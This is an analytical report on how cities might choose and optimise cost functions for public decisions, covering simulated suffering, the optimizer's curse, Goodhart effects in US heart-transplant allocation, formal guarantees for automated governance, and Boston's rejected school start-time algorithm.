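If models of human discomfort keep getting more detailed, one of them might eventually contain someone who suffers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has called harm to minds inside a computer "mind crime". Nobody thinks that Fanger's equations feel cold when they return a PMV of −2. But people's reactions to cold depend on pain, worry and memories of other winters, so researchers have a reason to add more of these to their models to improve predictions. The simulated residents of CitySim already have scores for hunger, energy, safety and social contact. The scores fall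 during the day, and when one drops below a threshold, the program may interrupt the resident's plans.

The case for taking this seriously usually begins with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one by one, with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Even when only chips are left, the person behaves as before and still complains when the room is cold. It is hard to say which replacement could have ended the feeling of cold, and David Chalmers concludes that experience depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. If he is right, a sufficiently exact simulation of a freezing tenant would feel the cold.

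It is disputed whether a simulation of pain would contain any pain. John Searle's best-known reply is that it would only describe pain, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet. But a simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The rainstorm comparison assumes that pain is more like rain than like addition, without showing that it is.

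When a language model in a current simulation writes that its character is miserable, it is continuing a text the way human texts usually do. It would write the same sentence whether or not anything felt miserable, so the sentence is very weak evidence of suffering. A cheerful sentence is likewise very weak evidence that there is no suffering. The entrepreneur in the tax simulation consists of a paragraph of description and a verdict on tax brackets, so it is much more like a character in a novel than a copy of a brain.

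Even a small probability that simulated people suffer could matter, because there are so many of them. Testing 1,000 schemes for a city of 100,000 residents means simulating 100 million winters, one for each resident under each scheme. Many of these winters will be bad, because an optimiser has to evaluate bad schemes to reject them. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that simulated residents suffer as real ones do, the expected harm would equal that of 10,000 real winters. Calculating D(p) would then cause expected harm as well as forecast it, and the cost function should include the harm from the search.

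Nobody has a good way to arrive at the figure of one in 10,000, though, and invented probabilities can make almost any computation look monstrous. Refusing to simulate can also harm people, because if the city can't test a risky scheme on a computer, it may test it on real tenants, who certainly feel the cold.

For the heating scheme, the council can avoid most of the dilemma. The regression that predicted life satisfaction better than four language models is a weighted sum of survey answers, and few people believe a weighted sum can suffer. The council can use a model of pipes and walls to estimate how many hours each flat would spend below 16 degrees, and get d from a survey of people who have lived in such cold.

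## What optimisation does to an imperfect function

A council's cost function will contain mistakes whether it comes from a debate, a survey or a simulation. How much they matter depends on how the council uses the function. Suppose that in flats between 15 and 21 degrees, tenants' satisfaction rises by about 0.2 points per degree. A straight line describes these flats well, but an optimiser that uses the line to choose a temperature will pick the hottest setting the boilers can reach, because the line is still rising at 35 degrees.

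Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, warn that anyone with a quantitative model of a social system can try to use it to optimise that system, since the mathematics is just as easy to apply to an inaccurate model. They mention that studies of success in life treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. That may be good enough to describe a population, but an optimiser selects options with extreme scores, and an option can have an extreme score because the model is wrong about it.

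### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose the city scores 100 heating schemes that are equally good, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average, so the winning scheme looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average scheme even though it is no better. The overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 schemes and about 3.9 with 10,000, so using a faster computer to score more schemes makes it larger. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name "optimizer's curse" to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler and relates the effect to overfitting in machine learning.

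Real schemes differ in quality, which makes the problem milder. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for language models that choose among revisions of themselves, and it applies equally well to heating:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is the expected maximum from the last paragraph (2.5 for 100 schemes), and h² is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences. If real quality also has a standard deviation of 1, then σ is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The winner looks about 3.5 better than average but is really about 1.8 better. The council should still choose it over the others, but should expect only half the gain its score shows when deciding whether it is worth its price. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws the same distinction for experiments, where picking the option with the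 best result can be right even though that result is exaggerated.

Adopting only schemes with a positive estimated gain doesn't solve this. If a scheme lowers welfare by 1 and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, it looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the estimate is about 1.5 too high on average.

The size of the effect in practice is in dispute. Several countries use algorithms to match refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, 2026) built an artificial version of this problem in which no matching could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation, which uses a predictive model to estimate how people would have fared elsewhere, still showed employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22%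 to 75%. Bastani and colleagues also sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them relied on this kind of evaluation.

Many of those papers offered safeguards, such as evaluating the policy with a second model trained on separate data. This removes errors due to chance. But if both models simplify the world in the same way, the second repeats the mistakes that the optimiser exploited in the first.

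Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, replied with real American data. The resettlement agency had placed people more or less at random, so some of them happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. Their checks estimated the algorithm's gains from how those people fared, without relying on any predictions, and gave more weight to people in cities that received few refugees. In the original study's data, 33.7% of refugees had found work. The model predicted that the algorithm would raise this by 13.2 percentage points, and the checks gave gains of 9.6 to 14.2 points. On newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points and the checks gave 4.3 to 8.6.

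This is decent evidence that the original gains were real, but weaker evidence of their size. One of the intervals runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 23.6. A city can run this check only if its past decisions contained some randomness, and most don't.

### Whatever the score leaves out pays for the rest

Random errors shrink with more data, but an interest missing from the function stays missing however much data the city collects. Suppose the city divides 100 million euros between pipe repairs (x) and home visits to frail tenants (y). Both do good, with diminishing returns:

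true welfare = √x + √y, where x + y = 100

The score counts only outages, so it rises with √x and is unaffected by the visits. Moving money from visits to pipes changes true welfare at the rate 1/(2√x) − 1/(2√y), which is positive while x is below 50 and negative above it. The same move changes the score at the rate 1/(2√x), which is always positive, so the optimiser keeps moving money until none is left for visits.

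| Pipes | Visits | Score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | **14.1** |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | **10.0** | 10.0 |

If the city starts in the first row, the score and true welfare rise together at first. An evaluation at that stage would confirm that the score works, and the city would have good reason to carry on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that when any number of interests compete for limited resources, optimising only some of them drives every omitted interest to its minimum, if the optimisation settles anywhere. The loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted interest can fall far enough and, roughly speaking, each interest has diminishing returns or rising costs. Their example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of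 content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of the four the designers put in the score, optimising it eventually lowers the total value across all four.

The theorem doesn't mean that a council has to list everything it cares about. Reliable heating also prevents illness, so illness can fall without being in the formula. An omission also does little harm if the city is wasting money, because the city can then improve the score without taking anything from anyone. The interests most at risk are those that cost money and that nobody counts, such as the home visits.

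### People change the figures

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. For example, a teacher who drills pupils for a test makes the scores less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts, and also teaches worse, the distortion Campbell warned about.

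American heart transplants provide unusually good evidence of both. In October 2018, the US replaced its three priority classes for heart patients with six. The new classes depend partly on how doctors treat a patient. Someone with a balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery, could qualify for status 2, the second-highest class, while someone with a long-term implanted pump would usually get only status 4. This gives doctors a reason to choose the balloon pump, an incentive that Anagnostides and colleagues call the "device game". They cite a study in which the share of patients with a balloon pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the change.

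*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) tests whether medical reasons alone could explain the growing use of balloon pumps, by comparing intensive care units that had something to gain with units that didn't. In seven American transplant centres, the share of patients with cardiogenic shock who received temporary devices rose from 25.4% to 42.6%. In seven other units, at Canadian hospitals or American ones without a transplant programme, it went from 24.5% to 24.1%. The study covers only 384 admissions, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for the increase that would apply only in the American transplant centres.

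Hospitals also responded quickly. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who joined the list in the winter after the change with patients from the winter before. It sorted the earlier patients into the new classes. After the change, the share of patients in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected. Researchers who simulated the new rule beforehand had assumed that hospitals would treat patients as before.

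Hospitals can also request an exception if they think a patient is sicker than the criteria suggest. The patient moves up immediately, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the boards approved 96.9% of 21,596 requests, and that a quarter of the patients had a new heart before the board received the paperwork. The boards later denied the requests of 115 of these patients. Without the upgrades, those hearts could have gone to any of 7,381 other candidates.

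Many doctors would call this clinical judgement. Six classes can't capture everything an experienced cardiologist sees, and a doctor who upgrades a patient may be correcting the formula's mistake. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* partly supports this view. Patients with exceptions in the top two classes died less often than others in those classes, but much more often than patients in the lower classes, so no other class would have suited them better.

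*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* finds that among high-urgency patients, excluding those on a heart-lung machine, balloon pump use rose from 12% to 42%, but deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7% and three-year survival after the transplant stayed about the same. Part of the fall in deaths could be an artefact, because moving less sick patients into the urgent group lowers its death rate even if nobody is better off.

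There is strong evidence that hospitals changed treatment in response to the rule, but only weak evidence that this caused deaths. The change did expose some patients to a device that can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs. The predicted spending that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was a biased measure of illness from the start, whereas urgency status became less reliable because the rule rewarded hospitals for changing it.

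### A formal guarantee and its price

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, whose table of permitted welfare functions appeared earlier, ask whether one can prove in advance that an automated government will serve its citizens. They model society as a Markov decision process. In each period society is in some state s, the policy π takes an action, and chance determines the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward is the power mean of everyone's utilities in the new state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per period, so the value of a policy is

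W(π, s) = expected sum over periods t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × (power mean of utilities in the state that follows period t)

A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any state, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

W(π, s) ≥ (value of the best possible policy) − ε

Here ε is the tolerated loss and δ is the tolerated chance of missing it. The planner doesn't know the true probabilities p of what will happen next, only a world model's estimates p̂. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that an aligned policy exists and that a computer could find it if, for every state and action,

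KL(p, p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones and is zero if they are identical. ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of a policy.

Let utilities run from 0 to 1 and let γ be 0.9. The discount factors add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so ΔW is 10. If the city tolerates a loss of a tenth of that range, ε is 1, and the limit is

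1² × 0.1⁴ / (8 × 10²) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷

For an event with a true 50% chance, such as a pipe bursting this winter, the model would have to put the chance between about 49.975% and 50.025%. Estimating a probability that precisely would require observing about four million identical pipes. If the city cares more about the future and sets γ at 0.99, but still tolerates a tenth of the range, the limit becomes 10,000 times stricter.

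The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a city with a worse model might still do well, but without the guarantee. The planning method in the proof is also computationally infeasible. Even with a perfect world model, it would have to look at least 64 periods ahead in this example and sample more than 50 billion possible next states for each action at every step. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that such policies could be the main tool for social decisions.

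They therefore propose a weaker standard. A policy is "safe" if, with high probability, none of its actions leads to a state from which even the best policy's expected welfare would be below some minimum ω. This standard can apply to any decision maker, including a language model that nobody understands. A separate program estimates the value of each action and blocks any below a threshold. The threshold includes a safety margin that grows with the world model's error. If no action passes, the system stops.

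This works with a less accurate model, but the model must still be very good. With the same figures and a minimum ω of 5, half the maximum, the margin blocks every action once KL exceeds about 0.001. That corresponds to an error of roughly two percentage points in the predicted risk for the pipe with a 50% chance of bursting. "Safe" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, since a policy that leaves tenants cold every winter would pass as long as somebody else could still fix the heating afterwards.

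Both results rest on the strong assumptions that the people in the society and their preferences never change, that utilities mean the same thing in every period, and that each person can observe and judge the whole state of society. The last assumption removes the problem of omitted interests, because each citizen's utility already includes everything that citizen cares about. The world model would already have to include responses such as the device game, for every rule the government might try. Fixed preferences also rule out the possibility that people get used to a cold flat. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that preferences change and say it isn't clear how to model this.

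### What a city can do instead

A council that is unsure of its weights can look for a scheme that does reasonably well under all the plausible ones. The table uses the three schemes and three sets of weights from the start of the report, and shows how much worse each scheme scores than the best one under each set. An hour without heat has a weight of 1 throughout, so the losses are comparable.

| Scheme | Loss with weights 2, 1, 1 | Loss with weights 2, 1, 2 | Loss with weights 10, 1, 1 | Largest loss |
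|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel vouchers | 12 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Pipe repairs | 0 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Backup boilers | 1 | 0 | 5 | **5** |

Backup boilers score close to the best option under every set of weights. Choosing them loses only 1 if the first set of weights was right, but the loss from this kind of caution grows as people add more extreme weights to the list. Anyone who wants to block a scheme can propose weights that make it score very badly. The method also can't protect an interest that has no weight in any of the sets.

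To guard against random errors, the council can compare pessimistic estimates. If one scheme promises a gain of 10, give or take 6, and another promises 8, give or take 1, the pessimistic figures are 4 and 7, so the council would choose the second. Bastani and colleagues list methods of this kind, along with penalties for moving far from the existing policy. Both approaches favour what the city already does, because it has the most data on that, so a new scheme can be rejected even when its estimated gain is larger.

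A cap on change has the same drawback but also helps with omitted interests. In the example with pipes and home visits, a city with a limit of 10 million a year takes three years to reach the best division and another five to abolish the visits, so somebody has time to notice the problem. If nobody does, the cap only delays the damage, and if the current policy is bad, people put up with it for longer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a stricter rule, holding every interest outside the score constant. This works perfectly in their model, but to apply it a city would have to identify the interests it had left out.

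Regular revision makes a cap much more useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimiser can keep improving things with an incomplete score if the score always contains the interests for which an extra unit of resources currently does the most good. This requires that changes between revisions are small and that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. Under further assumptions, the city could even reach the best possible outcome by revising the score every year to cover only two interests, the one where money does the most good and the one where it does the least, and freezing everything else. In practice, officials have to pay for extra surveys and visits to find out how the unmeasured interests are doing. Frequent revision also makes planning harder for anyone who depends on the rule, such as a family deciding whether to replace its boiler when the subsidy formula changes every spring.

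Pilots measure results instead of predicting them, but they take at least a winter and don't remove the winner's curse. If a city pilots five equally good schemes and measures each with the same standard error, the best result will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. A second trial of the winner gives an estimate without this bias. Pilots may also show how people respond to a rule, since hospitals adjusted to the heart rule within months, but only if participants expect the rule to last long enough to be worth gaming.

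Using several indicators makes gaming harder, especially if some are hard to influence. Ahn and colleagues suggest checking exception requests against a risk score that doesn't depend on the choice of treatment. But doctors give the sickest patients the most drastic devices, so a score that ignores treatment loses some information about how sick patients are. Anagnostides and colleagues also recommend random audits, with a penalty if a board finds that a device wasn't clinically justified. Audits can work even if they are rare, but they take up doctors' time, and a doctor who fears a penalty may withhold a device that a patient needs.

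Ahn and colleagues mainly propose reviewing exceptions before the patient moves up the waiting list. Urgent patients could die while the board deliberates, but only 1.1% of patients with exceptions died or became too ill for a transplant before the board received their application. After a national board began reviewing liver exceptions in 2019, decisions became faster and approvals rarer, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list.

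### Better data, more places or larger benefits

All of these remedies take money or staff that the council could spend on heating more flats. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) offer a way to compare such investments. They compute the welfare that the best selection rule would achieve for every combination of data quality, number of places and size of benefit, then see which change adds the most welfare per dollar.

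The main case is a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, based on a survey of 4,694 households. The programme uses a short questionnaire to identify poor households, which costs $13 per household, and pays $100 to each household it selects. Both amounts are in dollars adjusted for local prices. About a third of households are poor, and the programme starts with questionnaires from 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%.

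If the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, a small increase in places helps far more than a small increase in questionnaires. A likely reason is that the programme has data on 20 out of 100 households, six or seven of those 20 are poor, and it can pay only five. But a place costs nearly eight times as much as a questionnaire, and when Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues include the costs, they find that the programme already has about the right balance between the two.

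They then changed the objective to a utility function under which a small payment does eight times as much good for a household with half the consumption. Finding the very poorest now matters a great deal, and the programme should spend less on places and more on questionnaires. With this function and the data held at 20%, it would also do better to pay larger amounts to fewer people. With a bigger budget, the best plan is to make smaller payments to many more people.

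In the German case, a system identifies job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment so that caseworkers can help them early. Most of the benefit of prediction came from records of job seekers' past dealings with the employment agency. Under an assumed price for each further set of records, the agency should get the most useful data first and then spend its money on helping more people.

The choice of objective matters, as well as data and places. In the Ethiopian results, replacing a count of poor households with a utility function reversed the advice. Small refinements can matter much less. If a heating programme has places for 5% of the households that need one, changing a weight from 0.45 to 0.47 can at most change which households get them, and 95% will still go without. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis over a plausible range of assumptions, which a council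 could do with two or three quite different objectives. If adding places is the best option under all of them, the council can fund more places instead of adjusting the weights further.

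## Who may choose the function

Whatever the council funds, some residents will lose by it. They can ask why a formula they never agreed to should determine how warm their flats are, and measurement can't settle that question. In December 2017, Boston's school district published a computer-designed timetable meant to be cheaper, healthier and fairer than the old one. Parents protested, and the district dropped it about two weeks later.

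### Boston's school start times

School start times affect how many buses a district needs. One bus can serve three nearby schools that start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, but if all three start at 8:30, the district needs three buses. Convenient start times are therefore scarce. Boston hadn't changed its times in decades, partly because nobody could work out what a new timetable would cost.

In 2017, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition to plan Boston's school bus routes, then extended its algorithm to school start times. The algorithm looked for timetables that let teenagers sleep longer, got young children home before dark, gave priority to special education, cost less and shared the good start times more equally. The law professor Ellen Goodman gives the expected results in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political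 Process* (2019). Most parents want school to start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students started then, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common start time. Under the new one, about 54% of students in every major racial group would have started then. The city would also have saved up to $15 million.

To achieve this, 105 of the city's 125 schools had to change their times, according to the public radio station WBUR (2017). Its report on the first reactions, *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), says 94% of high schools would have started after 8 a.m., up from 27%. But 17 other schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30,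 although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. One father said it took almost two hours to get his three-year-old, who has a feeding tube and travels with a nurse, out of the house.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents brought signs such as "Families over algorithms" to a school committee meeting. On 22 December, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable in a letter, which the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* prints in full. Chang still thought the timetable would help students academically, but wrote that it disrupted families more than the district had intended. The city kept the new bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

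### What went wrong in Boston

One explanation is that the algorithm's objective gave too little weight to keeping each school near its current time. The team could, for example, have added the square of each school's shift to the cost function, so that one two-hour shift would count as much as four one-hour shifts. The measure of equality was also questionable, because equal shares of good start times don't mean equal burdens. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights lawyers' group opposed the plan because poorer households have less flexibility, so the same early finish is harder on them. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that a mother of five said at the protest meeting that she couldn't afford after-school care.

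A different school district offers a simpler example of a bad objective. *AI bus route fail* (2023) discusses a company whose software cut a district's bus routes from 730 to 600, which people called a "transportation disaster". Each remaining route had to do about 22% more work on average, and the stated goal of fewer routes did not penalize this.

Goodman puts more of the blame on the process. The district held 17 community meetings and its consultation reached about 10,000 people, but mostly before anyone could see what would happen to their own school. Families could not try out the model, and they then had nine months to rearrange their lives. The district offered after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but it had no procedure for reconsidering a single school's time.

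Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, at first helped write an article blaming the city's political process. He came to a third view after the algorithm's designers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where about 15% of families are. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he suggests that families with good start times had organised to defeat a plan that was better for most people, while those who would have gained followed the issue less closely.

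Suppose a heating scheme saves 9,000 households 20 euros each and costs 1,000 households 150 euros each, for a total gain of 30,000 euros. If people protest only when they have more than 50 euros at stake, the council will hear from up to 1,000 opponents and no supporters. It would hear from the same people if they each lost 300 euros and the scheme produced a total loss of 120,000 euros. The council therefore can't judge from the size of a protest whether the scheme is fair.

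Ito's photograph is weak evidence for the same reason, and the NAACP's opposition makes it hard to see the dispute as privileged families against everyone else. There is stronger evidence that both the objective and the process were bad. These two faults are related, because a few hours with a draft timetable would probably have shown the team how much parents cared about stability. Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equality, so somebody would still have had to choose between them.

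### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two of the Boston designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried again in San Francisco with a colleague, Zhen Lian. According to UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules*, they used a rougher estimate of bus costs so that the computer could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, rather than the 30 minutes it took in Boston. They narrowed the options to a few thousand affordable timetables and listed them in a spreadsheet, where policymakers could tick the constraints they cared about and see which timetables remained. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) adds that parents, principals and transport staff also used such tools, and attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded.

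In 2021, the district adopted new times for its 133 schools and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. A year later, a survey suggested that most parents and staff at elementary schools approved.

But San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts, so opponents couldn't simply defend the old timetable. Pupils were also learning at home because of the pandemic, so families had to change their routines anyway. The comparison suggests that letting people explore the options helps, but it can't show how much.

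### Is politics an optimisation problem?

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke uses the word "optipolitics" for the idea that one can frame and solve political questions as optimisation problems. In *Optipolitics* (2025), he defends a liberal democratic version against eight fundamental challenges. He concedes that nobody can yet overcome any of them satisfactorily, but argues that many are at least as hard for conventional representative democracy.

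Several problems with cost functions also arise in voting and legislatures. Arrow's theorem applies to elections as much as to algorithms. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on false answers was a result about voting long before people worried about the gaming of kidney scores. Legislatures also neglect interests that nobody measures, and the tax plans of Dutch parties implied welfare weights that few of their members would have defended in public.

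But the comparison leaves out how each system corrects its mistakes. Voters can remove a government they are unhappy with, without explaining which weight was wrong. To correct a formula, somebody has to identify the fault and express the correction as a term or a constraint. A mistake in a formula also affects every district at once, whereas a hundred representatives will make different mistakes. A problem that both systems share equally is not a reason to switch from one to the other.

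König and Wenzelburger (2020) argue in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* that algorithms can help to choose the means to an agreed goal, but that a society finds out what its goals should be through democratic politics. An algorithm can learn to predict loan defaults because records show who defaulted in the past, but no such record shows which policies were right, since citizens disagree about what counts as a good result and change their minds later.

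They also explain why people who lose a vote might accept the result. Citizens who disagree about the best policy can still agree on rules for making decisions, if those rules protect their basic rights and let them contest and later reverse decisions. On this view, a cost function binds a family whose school start time moves to 7:15 only if the family had a say in the function and can campaign to replace it, whether or not the function is correct.

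In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", a machine that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good and does it better than any parliament. People who value democracy only for its results would then have a duty to hand over power. People who value it because it treats citizens as equals might have to agree, since the machine wouldn't belong to a ruling class. The remaining reason to keep democracy is the value of living under laws we made ourselves. Lechterman isn't sure how much this is worth, and suspects many people would trade it for a large reduction in injustice.

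No machine comes close to fitting this description, and a council couldn't know if it had one. To check that the algocrat's decisions were better, the council would need a standard of "better", and choosing that standard is the task it hoped to delegate.

### Who controls the objective

The economist Maximilian Kasy sees power as the main issue. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) starts from the premise that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective, while people have many conflicting ones. Almost every decision by such a system therefore creates winners and losers, and whoever picks the objective strongly influences who they are. Kasy also suggests working backwards from welfare weights to measure whose interests the powerful represent.

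Kasy expects little from companies' ethics codes, because a company that maximises profit will follow them only as far as profit allows. He argues that public debate and binding collective decisions should set the objectives instead, and that the people whom a system affects in important ways should have a say, at more levels than the national election. He adds that this requires control of what he calls the "means of prediction", mainly data and computing power.

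The Boston case supports this last point. A public body controlled the objective there, but families couldn't run the model. They could reject the timetable at a meeting but couldn't show that a slightly different one would spare the Henderson School and need only a few more buses. If a heating company owns the only model of the city's pipes, the council's vote on the weights will likewise matter less than it appears to.

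Democratic control doesn't settle how much say each person should have. A family whose school day shifts by two hours seems to deserve more say than a taxpayer who saves a few dollars, but someone has to decide how much more. In Boston, teenagers had the most to gain, and most of them were too young to vote.

### The case for friction

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Virginia law professor Michael Livermore worries that algorithms can work too well. He argues that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials object to orders, judges block them and administrators demand reasons, which protects citizens from hasty or tyrannical government. An algorithm does what its objective specifies. If algorithms replace the people who might resist, a few people at the top can exercise far more power.

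Livermore uses "algocracy" for algorithms that assist institutions in which people still argue, and "algoarchy" for government without the resistance that such argument provides. Having a human in the loop isn't enough to prevent algoarchy, because thousands of isolated clerks clicking "approve" are unlikely to resist. His example is Albania, which announced that an AI system would select the winners of all government contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks this may be defensible in a country with a serious corruption problem. But discretion over contracts also lets local officials respond to their communities and build alliances against the governing coalition, and an algorithm designed to stop favouritism could also prevent them from doing so.

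Livermore tends to understate the drawbacks of friction. It protects the status quo, which in Boston was a timetable with fewer good start times for every racial group. It also helps those who have the time and confidence to cause it. A caseworker's discretion can help a claimant with an unusual problem, but the caseworkers in Amsterdam were more likely to wrongly flag women for investigation.

The argument is strongest where a decision is hard to reverse or gives the government power over its opponents. Boston's algorithm only produced a proposal, which public resistance stopped in two weeks. If the software had been able to reassign the buses and lock the school doors by itself, the protest would have started too late. A city could therefore let a program adjust boiler pressures overnight, but require a person to approve any decision to cut off a flat, and give that person the authority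 to refuse and some protection for doing so.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in the 1940s partly on the grounds that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, and that many of these facts concern a particular place at a particular moment. For example, a father knows how long his daughter needs to get ready in the morning, and a caretaker knows which radiator sticks. Prices reflect this knowledge without anyone having to collect it, because people act on what they know when they decide whether something is worth paying for. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets will be needed to aggregate information even in the far future, and that democracy will still be able to correct errors.

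One reply is that governments can now collect much of this knowledge. Lechterman describes a proposal by the writer Jamie Susskind for a "data democracy", in which travel patterns, purchases and even metabolic rates would show what citizens want in far more detail than votes do. A city could put a thermometer in every flat and read it every minute. Computing power is also less of a limit than it was. For example, Boston's algorithm searched a vast number of timetables in half an hour.

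This works fairly well for facts about people's circumstances, at least if they agree to share them, but less well for their preferences. Lechterman notes that impulse purchases and hours of scrolling may reveal people's vices more than what they value. Similarly, a thermometer in a cold flat doesn't show whether the tenant likes fresh air or can't afford heating.

Some of the relevant knowledge also doesn't exist until people have to choose. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) observes that few parents had connected high school start times with teenagers' lack of sleep before Boston commissioned the algorithm. Data on those parents would not have shown how many minutes of a teenager's sleep they would trade for an hour of childcare, because hardly any of them had thought about it. In San Francisco, too, policymakers worked out their priorities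 while looking at possible timetables.

More computing power doesn't help with this. Carissimo and Korecki mention the common belief that when optimisation fails, a bigger and more powerful method would have succeeded. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) criticises the same assumption in politics, that algorithms could take charge once the data and tools improve. The city can instead show people real options and ask again whenever the options change, although this is slower than reading a database.

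Hayek's objection doesn't make the market a good substitute in these cases. A city that auctioned 8:30 school starts would learn a lot about what families would pay, but the best times would go to the richest neighbourhoods.

### A software delegate for every citizen

The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a personal bot, which would learn its owner's views and negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. The idea resembles the voting models in *WeBuildAI*, but would cover a whole country and every subject. It is appealing because each elected politician represents voters on hundreds of issues, so a voter who agrees with a candidate about schools may have to accept the same candidate's views on heating. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) develops a similar proposal, in which each AI agent would read every bill and vote as its owner would, and owners could step in whenever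 they wanted to decide for themselves.

Lechterman doubts that a politician's only job is to process preferences, since good politicians also know how to find expertise, negotiate and judge when a popular idea won't work. He also expects citizens with more education and free time to train their bots better, which would widen inequalities. His most serious criticism is that using bots bypasses public debate, where people hear one another's reasons and sometimes discover that they were wrong. A bot trained on a Boston parent's opinions in 2016 would have represented those opinions efficiently, but it would not have taken teenagers' sleep into account unless the parent had learned about it.

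Bots' errors could also change the result. Suppose 55% of residents favour a scheme. If the bots cast the wrong vote for 20% of the people on each side, the scheme still passes with 53% of the vote. If they cast the wrong vote for 20% of supporters but only 5% of opponents, support falls to 46% and the scheme fails. Millions of bots that run on the same language model could easily share a bias of this kind, and an owner who sees only one vote would struggle to detect it.

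Lavi takes several dangers seriously, including manipulation of the agents through the news they read and the loss of the secret ballot. She considers power the most pressing, because someone would have to build the system centrally and then step aside, which people who gain power rarely do. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that nobody will ever use the model if nobody develops it. That argument supports experimenting with such a system but not trusting it with legislation.

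*Democracy on Mars 3* discusses a milder use of the technology, an AI adviser that helps voters work out what they want and which policies would deliver it. The adviser could be biased too, but its users at least see the advice before voting. For a heating scheme, it could show tenants how each option would affect their bills and the coldest flats in the city, and leave the choice to them.

### Four ways to choose the weights

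The council has to give the job of choosing the weights to somebody. The table compares four arrangements in their simplest forms.

| Arrangement | Who sets the weights | Who can contest them | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected members | Voters, and courts if the weights violate rights | A new majority |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents drawn by lot, after discussion | The elected body that receives the proposal | That body, or a later assembly |
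| Agency with public comment | Officials | Anyone who comments, and sometimes courts | The agency, or the legislature above it |
| Learned function with periodic approval | A model fitted to people's choices | Whoever votes on the approval | Engineers who retrain it, if the vote goes their way |

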